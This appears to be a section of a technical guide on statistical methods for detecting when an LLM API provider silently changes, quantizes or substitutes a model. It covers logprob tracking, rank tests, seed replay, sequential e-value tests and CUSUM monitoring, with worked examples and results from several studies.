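Log probabilities remove the randomness of drawing a token and leave only the server's numerical noise. At T = 1, a text-only test needs about 6,300 replies per side to detect a shift of 0.1 in the gap between two tied tokens' scores. With log probabilities, the auditor can read the gap directly, because it equals the difference between the two values. If noise makes that difference vary from request to request with a standard deviation of s, the number of requests per side is about

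n ≈ 7.85 × 2s² / 0.1².

With s = 0.05, this comes to four. If the server had no noise, one request before and one after the change would be enough.

Each request also covers 5 to 20 tokens, so a change that doesn't affect one pair of tokens may still show up in other pairs.

### Logprob tracking step by step

Chauvin and colleagues turned this idea into a method called logprob tracking:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for a single output token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens.
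2. Collect ten such responses for the reference sample and ten for the detection sample.
3. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response leaves out a token on the list, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response.
4. Average each token's log probability within each sample.
5. Calculate the test statistic S, the mean absolute difference between the two samples' averages across all the tokens on the list.
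6. Use the permutation procedure to turn S into a p-value.

Here is an example with two responses per side from an API that returns only two log probabilities. The values in brackets fill gaps.

| Response | "The" | "It" | "I" |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reference 1 | −1.50 | −1.90 | (−1.90) |
| Reference 2 | −1.54 | −1.94 | (−1.94) |
| API 1 | −1.70 | −1.80 | (−1.80) |
| API 2 | −1.74 | (−1.82) | −1.82 |
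| Difference between averages | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

S is (0.20 + 0.11 + 0.11)/3 = 0.14. The smallest possible p-value is 1/3 with two responses per side and 1 in 92,378 with ten.

The third step tends to understate changes because a missing token's true log probability is no higher than the lowest one listed and could be far lower. If the true value for "I" in the reference were −4, its rise to −1.82 would count as only 0.11.

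### Results on small changes

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on the 290 altered models in TinyChange, and logprob tracking had the highest average ROC AUC. The token counts cover both samples.

| Method | ROC AUC | 95% interval | Input tokens | Output tokens |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | 28 | 20 |
| Accuracy on 100 MMLU questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | 210,000 | 9,900 |
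| Hamming MMD test | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | 29,000 | 20,000 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall scores don't clearly show which is better. The better reasons to prefer logprob tracking are that it used a tiny fraction of the tokens and did better on the smallest changes. It detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, the mildest pruning in the benchmark, with an AUC of at least 0.9. It also detected a single step of full fine-tuning, though LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect.

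The choice of prompt made little difference. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts with average lengths from 1.5 to 33 tokens, and the longest improved the AUC by about one percentage point over the shortest. Log probabilities are precise enough to show a general change to the weights even when the prompt is just "x", but such a prompt would miss a filter that affects only one topic.

A change can also leave the first token unaffected. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens replies at busy times by making the token that ends a reply more likely. They consider such changes rare.

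### Thirty-seven suspected changes on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of these were on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so there may have been 35 separate events.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
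| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fireworks AI | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

At the overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, OpenAI's endpoints would have shown about six changes. They showed none, which suggests they were more stable than average, at least with respect to large shifts.

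The rule for counting a change was much stricter than the laboratory test. S had to stand out from the endpoint's own history and also exceed 1.0, which means that the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would probably not have counted. Short faults were also hard to catch, because the rule compared one day's average with the next, and a six-hour fault moves a daily average by only a quarter as much as one that lasts all day.

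No provider confirmed a change. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One case on Chutes looked superficial, because the token names changed but their probabilities did not, which probably points to a new tokenizer. The 37 cases are therefore evidence that responses shifted, but some of the shifts may have had harmless causes.

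### How many APIs return log probabilities

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to all 813 endpoints then on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities when asked. These included all the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. Fireworks AI and Azure returned five values per token, xAI returned eight, and the others returned 20.

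The share may have changed since then. In February 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues still wrote that only "a fraction of public endpoints" provided log probabilities, one of their reasons for developing a text-only method. An auditor can check whether a particular endpoint provides them by sending a single request.

Providers can also make the method more expensive while still offering log probabilities. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

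A dishonest provider could recognise the prompt "x" and return stored values. Since almost any short prompt works, the auditor can switch between several, each with its own reference sample. The provider still supplies the log probabilities, but an auditor with a local copy of the model can calculate them independently.

### Ranking one paid reply among many free ones

Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test for auditors who can run the claimed model themselves. The auditor sends each of 100 prompts to the API once and generates 100 local replies to each. If the API serves the same model, its reply comes from the same distribution as the local replies, so it is equally likely to take any rank among them.

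The auditor ranks the replies by giving each one a score. At every position in a reply, the local model orders all the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least likely. The reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' places in those orderings, so a reply scores 0 if its token at every position is the most likely one.

Suppose the API returns a three-token reply whose tokens were the model's first, first and fourth choices. Its score is (ln 1 + ln 1 + ln 4)/3 = 0.46. Ten local replies to the same prompt score

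0, 0, 0, 0.23, 0.23, 0.37, 0.46, 0.60, 0.69 and 0.83.

Six of them score lower than the API's reply and one ties with it. The rank is

r = (number lower + U × number tied) / number of local replies,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties fairly. If U is 0.3, then r = (6 + 0.3 × 1)/10 = 0.63.

One rank proves nothing, but the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. With the m ranks sorted from lowest to highest, its statistic is

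ω² = 1/(12m) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2m) − rᵢ)².

For four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.15, 0.35, 0.63 and 0.90 give ω² = 0.02, while ranks of 0.63, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.54. The threshold for α = 0.05 is about 0.46, so the auditor would report a change for the second set. High ranks mean that the API repeatedly returns tokens that are unlikely under the true model, as a damaged model might. Low ranks mean its replies are too predictable, for example because the provider has lowered the temperature.

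The score reduces each reply to a single number, so some changes can go undetected. For example, a reply made up of second, second and first choices also scores 0.46, so the score would stay the same if the API returned that reply instead of the one above. Opposite shifts on different prompts can also cancel out, as with any pooled score.

A prompt with only one likely reply is of little use, because the API's reply ties with nearly all the local ones, so r is close to the random number U.

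### What 100 paid replies can detect

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with two others, giving each test 100 API replies of up to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. The Hamming MMD test used 10 prompts with 10 replies each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test pooled the scores from all prompts and compared the API's scores with the local ones. The figures are average power at α = 0.05 as the share of requests sent to the altered model rises from 0% to 100%.

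| Change | Rank test | Hamming MMD | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Hidden jailbreaking prompts (six cases) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.85 to 0.87 |

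An average of 0.90 means that the test detects the change once roughly a tenth of requests reach the altered model. With an average of 0.64, about 36% of requests must reach it. So 100 replies can reveal a hidden jailbreaking prompt that affects a small part of the traffic, but a provider could send a third of requests to a 4-bit model and have a good chance of escaping detection. None of the three tests is much use against 8-bit weights with only 100 replies.

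Zhu and colleagues trained their LoRA versions with a learning rate a hundred times TinyChange's. On these versions, the rank test had more power than the other two tests at every stage of training. It also did best when the provider replaced the model with one of four others, and when the provider used a different temperature.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the rank test. Zhu and colleagues chose the rank test's score from five candidates by trying them on the same models and several of the same alterations. The threshold for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was also too strict. When only the type of GPU differed, the test reported a change in at most 0.4% of trials instead of the intended 5%, probably because both samples came from the same prompts and so were more alike than the test assumes. A correctly set threshold would have given it more power.

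In the same check, the rank test reported a change in 6% of trials for Mistral and Gemma and in 9% for Llama. The Hamming test reported one in 8% to 14% of trials. An auditor whose hardware differs from the provider's should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on several types of GPU.

On live endpoints in 2025, the rank test rejected Llama-3.2 3B in 96% of trials on Nebius and 99% on Novita. It rejected Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in only 19% of trials, while the Hamming test rejected it in all of them. The Hamming test did so because each reply was missing a space at the start, which moved every character out of line with the reference. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

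### How much free reference replies help

A local copy lets the auditor make the reference sample as large as they like, which helps less than one might hope. For small changes, the noise in the Hamming MMD is proportional to 1/n_ref + 1/N, where n_ref is the total number of reference replies and N the number from the API. The test is therefore about as powerful as one with

2 / (1/n_ref + 1/N)

replies on each side. With 250 API replies, this gives:

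| Reference replies | Equivalent replies on each side |
| :- | :- |
| 250 | 250 |
| 500 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 488 |
| Unlimited | 500 |

Free reference replies help at most as much as doubling the API sample. This is consistent with the slight gain that Gao and colleagues measured for the Hamming test. The L1 test gained more, probably because a larger reference sample contains more exact matches for the API's replies.

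The rank test uses 10,000 local replies for each audit, but its advantage over the Hamming test probably comes more from its score than from the number of replies. The score uses the probability the local model assigns to each token, which a Hamming comparison can't get from any number of extra text samples.

### Comparing replies with exact probabilities

A local copy can also calculate the exact probability of any reply. In principle, this makes the reference sample unnecessary, because the auditor can use a goodness-of-fit test to compare the number of times each reply occurs with the number the model predicts. The L1 version adds up the differences:

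Σ |observed count − N × predicted probability|

The sum should cover every possible reply, but there are far too many 50-token replies to evaluate. Gao and colleagues therefore included only the replies that the API had returned. They tested several such approximations on Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B.

The best of these tests had more power than the corresponding two-sample tests with fewer than about 1,000 API replies, but less power with more replies. Knowing the exact probabilities should never reduce power, so Gao and colleagues suspect that leaving out the unseen replies biases the statistic. The L1 version was among the worst. If all 250 replies are different and each had almost no chance of appearing, every term in the sum is close to 1, so the total is close to 250 whichever model generated them.

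Most paid audits use fewer than 1,000 replies, and these tests did better in that range. But outperforming a two-sample test that relies on identical replies doesn't show that they would also outperform the Hamming test, so an auditor should compare them with the Hamming test in a simulation before choosing.

Probabilities are easier to use token by token. The cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability) over all the tokens in the API's replies, using probabilities calculated by the local model. It rises when a larger share of the tokens are unlikely, and every token contributes, including those in replies that occur only once.

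### Matching the provider's random draws

All these methods have to allow for the randomness of sampling. Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, removes this randomness by repeating the provider's random draw. The server generates its random numbers from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed and the sampling program can reproduce them.

Many servers draw a token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and choosing the highest total. Suppose "blue" has a score of 2.0 and "green" 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces 0.1 for "blue" and 0.9 for "green". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so a correct server must return "green". If the API returns "blue", its divergence score is 0.3, the difference between the totals. An auditor without the seed would see "blue" as an ordinary reply.

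With the right model and seed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The verifier needs only one pass through each reply, instead of generating 100 replies to every prompt. The table shows how reliably the average score identified altered versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The values are AUCs restricted to false-alarm rates of up to 1%, scaled so that 0.5 is chance.

| Output tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache |
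| :- | :- | :- |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In their abstract, Karvonen and colleagues claim an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that is the ordinary AUC, which averages over all false-alarm rates. At the low false-alarm rates an auditor needs, 1,000 tokens is a safer figure. The rank test, by comparison, uses up to 3,000 output tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also report detecting 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, although their models and 8-bit format differ from those on which the rank test failed.

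This precision requires the provider to let customers set the seed for each request and either disclose its sampling program or use a standard one, such as the one in vLLM. A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs no shared seed and detected 4-bit weights from as few as two to four tokens, but the provider has to send compressed records of the model's internal calculations with its replies. This version also doesn't check how the provider sampled the tokens.

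When the seed is unavailable, Karvonen and colleagues recommend cross-entropy, which needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect quantization. It is also easier to evade. In their experiments, a provider could hide 4-bit weights by adjusting the temperature until the average cross-entropy matched the expected value.

At temperature zero there is no random draw to reproduce, so any customer with a local copy can check whether the API chose the most likely token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran this check on five providers of Llama-3.1 8B, using about 500,000 output tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the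 difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the true model only at temperature zero.

### Which access suits which auditor

Outsiders have no local copy of a closed model, so they can't use the rank test or DiFR. They can only compare the endpoint with its own past outputs or with another endpoint that offers the same model. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, logprob tracking is the obvious choice. If it returns only text, border inputs are almost as sensitive, provided the endpoint has any. The developer of a closed model has the weights, so it can use a local-copy test to check the cloud companies that resell the model.

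The best way to check whether an endpoint serves a model's published weights depends on how far the customer trusts the provider. Replaying replies at temperature zero is a simple way to find honest mistakes. If the provider might cheat, the rank test is safer, because it works at ordinary temperatures and sends each prompt only once. Logprob tracking can also compare an endpoint with a local copy, but it is so sensitive that a difference in hardware or software could trigger an alarm. It works better as a frequent check for changes over time. After an alarm, the customer can run the rank test to find out whether the endpoint still matches the published weights.

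Some open-weight models are too large for the auditor to run. Gao and colleagues could not run Llama-3.1 405B locally, so they compared four providers' endpoints with one another. This comparison can identify a provider that differs from the rest, but not a fault they all share.

Regulators and large customers may be able to get more access than the public API offers. Log probabilities make frequent monitoring practical, even for a closed model. If the model is open-weight and they can control the random seed, they can verify ordinary replies almost token by token.

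## Testing in sequence and stopping early

The tests described so far are run once, on a fixed number of replies. Since every reply costs money, an auditor may prefer to check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary p-value raises the false-alarm rate, because each check is another chance for the p-value to fall below α when the API hasn't changed.

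The table shows what happens on an unchanged endpoint if the auditor recalculates the p-value after each equal batch of replies and stops when it falls below 0.05. The figures assume that the statistic follows a bell curve.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
| :- | :- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, point out that with most common tests, someone who keeps collecting data is certain to get a significant result eventually. Testing new replies every hour at α = 0.05 also produces false alarms, about 438 a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one on the first day is 71%.

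*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms on two datasets while monitoring a language model that grades other models' answers. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed in one dataset and 67% in the other. A method based on e-values raised false alarms on 3% of such streams and still detected each kind of real change in at least 83% of runs.

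### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two exact hypotheses and updates the comparison after every reply. In the colour example, suppose the auditor knows from a local copy that the old model answers "blue" 50% of the time and wants to detect a rise to 60%. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each "blue" multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each "green" by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

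The auditor stops at either of two thresholds. For α = 0.05 and 80% power, Wald's approximations are:

- report a change when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16;
- report no change when it falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21.

The expected number of replies is the average distance the logarithm of the ratio has to travel, divided by its average movement per reply. If the share has risen to 60%, the average movement is

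0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201.

The test ends at the upper threshold 80% of the time and at the lower one 20% of the time, so it needs about

(0.8 × ln 16 + 0.2 × ln 0.21) / 0.0201 ≈ 95 replies.

If nothing has changed, it needs about 66. A fixed test of the same hypotheses needs 153. (The earlier figure of 189 was for a test that looks for shifts in both directions.)

The test saves replies only on average. When the share has risen to 60%, roughly one run in six takes more than 153 replies. The test is also slowest when the true share lies between the two hypothesized values. Ramdas and Wang found this when they simulated the same coin-like problem with both error rates set to 5%. Their fixed-size test needed 280 observations.

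| True probability | Average observations, sequential test |
| :- | :- |
| 50% (no change) | 138 |
| 55% | 235 |
| 60% (the planned change) | 139 |
| 65% | 76 |

Wald proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of his sequential probability ratio test can have a smaller expected sample size under either of the two hypotheses being compared. But the auditor must specify both hypotheses exactly to use the test, and usually knows neither distribution for long API replies.

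### E-values as winnings in a fair game

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed. One way to get an e-value is to bet against the hypothesis that the endpoint is unchanged.

The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each reply, they stake a fraction λ of it on "blue" at even odds. A "blue" reply multiplies their wealth by 1 + λ, and a "green" one by 1 − λ. If the two colours are still equally likely, the expected multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. If "blue" has become more common, a sensible strategy makes money, so the auditor's wealth measures the evidence for a change. With λ = 0.2, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, the same as in Wald's test.

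Ville's inequality turns wealth into a test. It states that on an unchanged endpoint

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose a gambler starts a fair game with a wealth of 1 and stops if it reaches 20, which happens with probability q. Their average final wealth is at least 20q but can't exceed the 1 they started with, so q is at most 1/20. An auditor who reports a change when their wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if they check their wealth after every reply and continue indefinitely.

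How long this takes depends on the growth rate, the average logarithm of the multiplier:

expected replies ≈ ln(1/α) / growth rate.

For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 3.00/0.0201, or about 149 replies. At α = 0.01, it gives 229. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that for very small α, no test of this kind can stop sooner than the formula gives for the best possible bets.

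The expected number of replies also depends on the stake. The table gives this number at α = 0.05 for an auditor who always stakes 20% and for one who knows the best stake, which here is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of "blue".

| True share of "blue" | Always staking 20% | Best stake |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 55% | wealth does not grow | 598 |
| 60% | 149 | 149 |
| 65% | 74 | 66 |
| 70% | 49 | 36 |

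Halving the shift again quadruples the number of replies needed to detect it, but only if the auditor also halves the stake. An auditor who sets the stake for a 10-point rise when the true rise is 5 points may never detect the change, because the losses cancel the gains.

The same approach can check a provider's bills. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies wealth by 1 + λE after each reply, where E is the number of tokens the provider reports minus an estimate of how many the model uses for that text.

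### Betting when neither distribution is known

*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) extends the game to two unknown distributions and the maximum mean discrepancy. In each round, the auditor takes one reply x from the reference and one reply y from the API, both to the same prompt. From the earlier rounds they have built a function f, which gives a reply a high score if it resembles past reference replies more than past API replies. The wealth then changes by the factor

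1 + λ(f(x) − f(y)).

If the model hasn't changed, x and y are interchangeable, so f(x) − f(y) averages zero. The scores must have a known limit so that the factor can't become negative. The Hamming kernel meets this condition because two replies can't match at more than L positions.

The auditor must also choose λ without knowing the size of the change. A common method picks the stake that would have earned the most in the rounds so far. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* that the early rounds understate how well the current f predicts, because they used a poor version built from only a few replies. They instead leave out each past pair in turn, rebuild f from the others, and check how well it predicts the missing pair. They also stake less while the estimate is uncertain. In their experiments, this method had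 more power than earlier betting strategies.

Each round of the sequential test uses up a reference reply, which is a practical difficulty for monitoring. A local copy can generate as many replies as needed, but for a closed model with 50 stored replies to a prompt, the test on that prompt ends after 50 rounds. A permutation test can compare all 50 with a handful of new replies at every check, although reusing them creates a different problem, discussed below.

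### When a fixed test is cheaper

A betting test that stops only to report a change saves no queries on an unchanged endpoint unless it raises a false alarm. At α = 0.05, it will therefore reach the auditor's spending limit at least 95% of the time. As *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) explains, this is the main difference from Wald's test, which can also stop by accepting that nothing has changed. Most monitoring checks find no change, so most of the saving has to come from stopping early in those cases.

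A fixed test is also better when the auditor has a firm limit on the number of replies. For the rise from 50% to 60%, a fixed test with 153 replies has 80% power, while a betting test that gives up after 153 replies has about 64%. The betting test loses power because Ville's inequality bounds the false-alarm rate over an unlimited number of replies, and this auditor stops at 153. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a test with a known end can use a lower threshold. Here, lowering the wealth threshold from 20 to roughly 13 would keep the false-alarm rate near 5% and raise the power to about 72%.

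Speed can matter more than the number of requests. An auditor can send 250 requests in parallel and finish within minutes, but one who decides after each reply whether to stop has to wait for that reply before sending the next request. Sending requests in small batches reduces the waiting, but the test can then stop only at the end of a batch. For a check that uses just 15 replies, stopping early saves too little to justify the added complexity.

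Auditors can also use a pilot to estimate a fixed query budget. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, do this with IRIS, an audit that asks models for random numbers or strings. They first collect replies from the genuine model and likely substitutes, and measure how often averages over one to four replies rank the genuine model and a substitute in the wrong order. This error rate falls roughly exponentially as the number of replies grows. For example, if it is 20% with one reply, 10% with two and 5% with three, six replies should bring it below 1%. They fix the number of replies before querying the suspect endpoint, so they can't stop early when the results happen to suit them.

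For a set of related Qwen3 models, choosing each pair's budget this way met the target error for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of replies at the same total cost. However, the method needs samples from the likely substitutes, and a budget fitted to them may be too small to detect a subtler change.

### A sequential test for shifts in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to test for changes in one chosen behaviour. They send each prompt to a baseline model and to the current one, and an automatic scorer rates both replies between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier prompts, learns which scores are typical of the baseline. If b is the score of the baseline's reply and b′ that of the current model's, the wealth is multiplied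 by the betting score

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

If ε = 0, the baseline's reply gets φ = 0.1 and the current model's reply gets φ = −0.2, the wealth rises by 30%. The auditor reports a change once the wealth reaches 1/α.

The tolerance ε allows for shifts too small to matter. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference in φ that any network of the chosen kind can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε), so dividing by exp(ε) keeps the expected betting score at or below 1. Even a small tolerance makes real changes harder to prove. With ε = 0.0038, this division reduces the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts.

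In the toxicity study, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. They used α = 0.05, no tolerance, and up to 2,000 prompts per test. For Llama, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further from the original. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

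They then fine-tuned Llama-3 on five sets of ordinary tasks and allowed for some change in toxicity. They set a strict tolerance, ε = 0.0038, by measuring how far toxicity moved when they changed only the sampling settings, including raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2. With up to 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five fine-tuned versions every time at low tolerances. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

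In the translation study, the tolerance was the distance between Llama-3 with and without worked examples in its prompt (ε = 0.0072). The test compared Llama-3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. Aya-23-8B translates much better, with an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) of 0.30 against 0.17 for Llama-3, so this result gives little information about detecting subtle changes.

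The test's weak point is the choice of tolerance, ε. For two of the fine-tuned versions, the estimated distance kept growing as the network received more data, until the dataset ran out. An ε estimated from a few hundred prompts may therefore be too small for a test that runs for thousands. Two of the tolerance settings at which no alarm should have occurred produced 3 alarms in 24 tests. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this is not strong evidence of a fault.

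The test also detects only changes in what the scorer measures. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a backdoor that appears on rare prompts. The narrow focus is an advantage for a customer concerned about a specific behaviour, because changes that don't affect that behaviour raise no alarm.

### Stability Monitor and the reuse of one baseline

Stability Monitor, which Leshin and colleagues presented in May 2026, applies e-values to repeated checks of an endpoint. It comes from the vendor VAIL, which has an interest in its success. Each check collects 800 replies and compares them with the same baseline, which gives a p-value. The system combines the p-values so far into one measure of evidence. When this measure passes a threshold, the system reports a change and uses the latest replies as the new baseline.

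In the validation on a local server, the system caught four of the five changes at the next hourly fingerprint, but the small drop in temperature took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. Accumulating evidence helps in this case because no single comparison was convincing enough. If the threshold was 20 and the evidence started at 1, each fingerprint multiplied the evidence by only about 1.18 on average.

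Whether the method controls false alarms depends on how it combines the p-values. A standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

e = 1 / (2√p),

which gives 5 for p = 0.01 and 0.5 for p = 1, and averages 1 if p is evenly spread between 0 and 1. Two p-values of 0.01 would multiply to 25, enough to report a change at α = 0.05. But Ramdas and Wang require each bet to be fair given everything that came before. P-values that share a baseline don't meet this condition.

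Suppose the baseline happens to contain too many "blue" replies. Later samples from the unchanged endpoint will then tend to look too "green" by comparison, so a small p-value makes the next one more likely to be small. Because these p-values share the same baseline, multiplying them counts the same chance error many times.

In the two-colour case, with a baseline the same size as each later sample, the product grows without limit whenever the baseline is more than about 1.4 standard errors from the true share. This happens for about 16% of baselines, and every one of them eventually leads to a false alarm. With a baseline ten times as large, it happens for fewer than 1% of baselines.

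Leshin and colleagues cite the e-value literature but don't state which formula they use, so it is unclear whether their system has this flaw. They report no false alarms in the validation, but they don't say how long the stable periods were, and a slowly growing error would show up only in long ones.

An auditor has several ways to avoid the problem:

- **Use separate reference replies for each check.** This makes multiplication valid but uses up the stored replies.
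- **Calculate the old probabilities exactly from a local copy.** There is then no baseline sample to be unlucky.
- **Add the e-values instead of multiplying them.** The auditor fixes the number of checks in advance, divides each e-value by that number and keeps a running total. The total never falls and its expected final value is at most 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however the checks depend on each other.

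The last method is safe but weak. With 24 planned checks and α = 0.05, the e-values must add up to 480. Eighteen p-values of 0.01 would give e-values totaling only 90, so the method would probably have missed the temperature change.

### Monitoring without an end

A single test checks once whether the endpoint differs from the reference, but a monitor runs for years and the change may come at any time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as change-point detection, in which observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. Any alarm rule that can react to late changes will eventually raise a false alarm, so the useful measures are the average time between false alarms and the average delay in detecting a real change.

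A betting test with one lifetime α avoids most false alarms but is slow to detect a change that comes late. The auditor who stakes 20% on "blue" slowly loses money while nothing changes. After 1,000 replies, their wealth is typically about a billionth of its starting value. If the share of "blue" then rises to 60%, they need about 1,160 more replies for their wealth to reach 20, compared with 149 if the share had been 60% from the start.

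The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, fixes this by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − usual value − slack).

Here xₜ is the latest measurement, and the slack is a margin that keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses the same design to monitor a classifier for bias that slowly returns.

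For example, suppose a daily distance between new and stored replies is usually 0.20, the slack is 0.05, and the alarm threshold is 0.30.

| Day | Distance | Change in S | S |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.31 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.35 | +0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.29 | +0.04 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.38 | +0.13 | 0.33 (alarm) |

A rule that raised an alarm only when a single distance exceeded 0.5 would have missed this change. The alarm comes on day 6, but S was last at zero on day 2, so the change probably began on day 3.

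With exact hypotheses, the auditor can add the logarithm of Wald's ratio, ln 1.2 or ln 0.8, after each reply and reset the sum to zero whenever it goes negative. If the threshold is h, the average time between false alarms is at least eʰ replies, and the detection delay is about h divided by the growth rate. At 15 replies an hour, or 131,400 a year, the auditor would set h = ln 131,400 = 11.8 for one false alarm a year. Detecting the rise from 50% to 60% then takes about 585 replies, or 39 hours. Allowing only one false alarm in ten years adds less than eight hours to the delay.

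These formulas assume independent replies and a known starting distribution. On a real endpoint, the auditor should set the threshold by running the monitor over a long period when the model did not change. A threshold set on another model may fail. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini to detect when answers get worse in long conversations. Without adjustment, the rule caught only 6 of 18 declines in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B.

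Narrow changes also take longer to detect. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which uses e-values to monitor probability forecasts. PITMonitor detected changes about as often as the best competing methods, but took much longer when only part of the data had changed.

### Watching many endpoints

False alarms add up across endpoints as they do across hours. Hourly tests of the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tracked would total about 1.66 million a year. To limit the expected number of false alarms to one a year across all endpoints, an auditor would need α ≈ 0.0000006 for each test. A permutation test on ten responses per side can't reach that level, because its smallest possible p-value is 1 in 92,378. An auditor who raised an alarm only at that p-value could still get about 18 false alarms a year.

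Monitoring a larger number of endpoints is easier with CUSUM. For k endpoints, the auditor adds ln k (5.2 for 189 endpoints) to the threshold. In the example above, this lengthens the detection delay from 585 to about 845 replies per endpoint.

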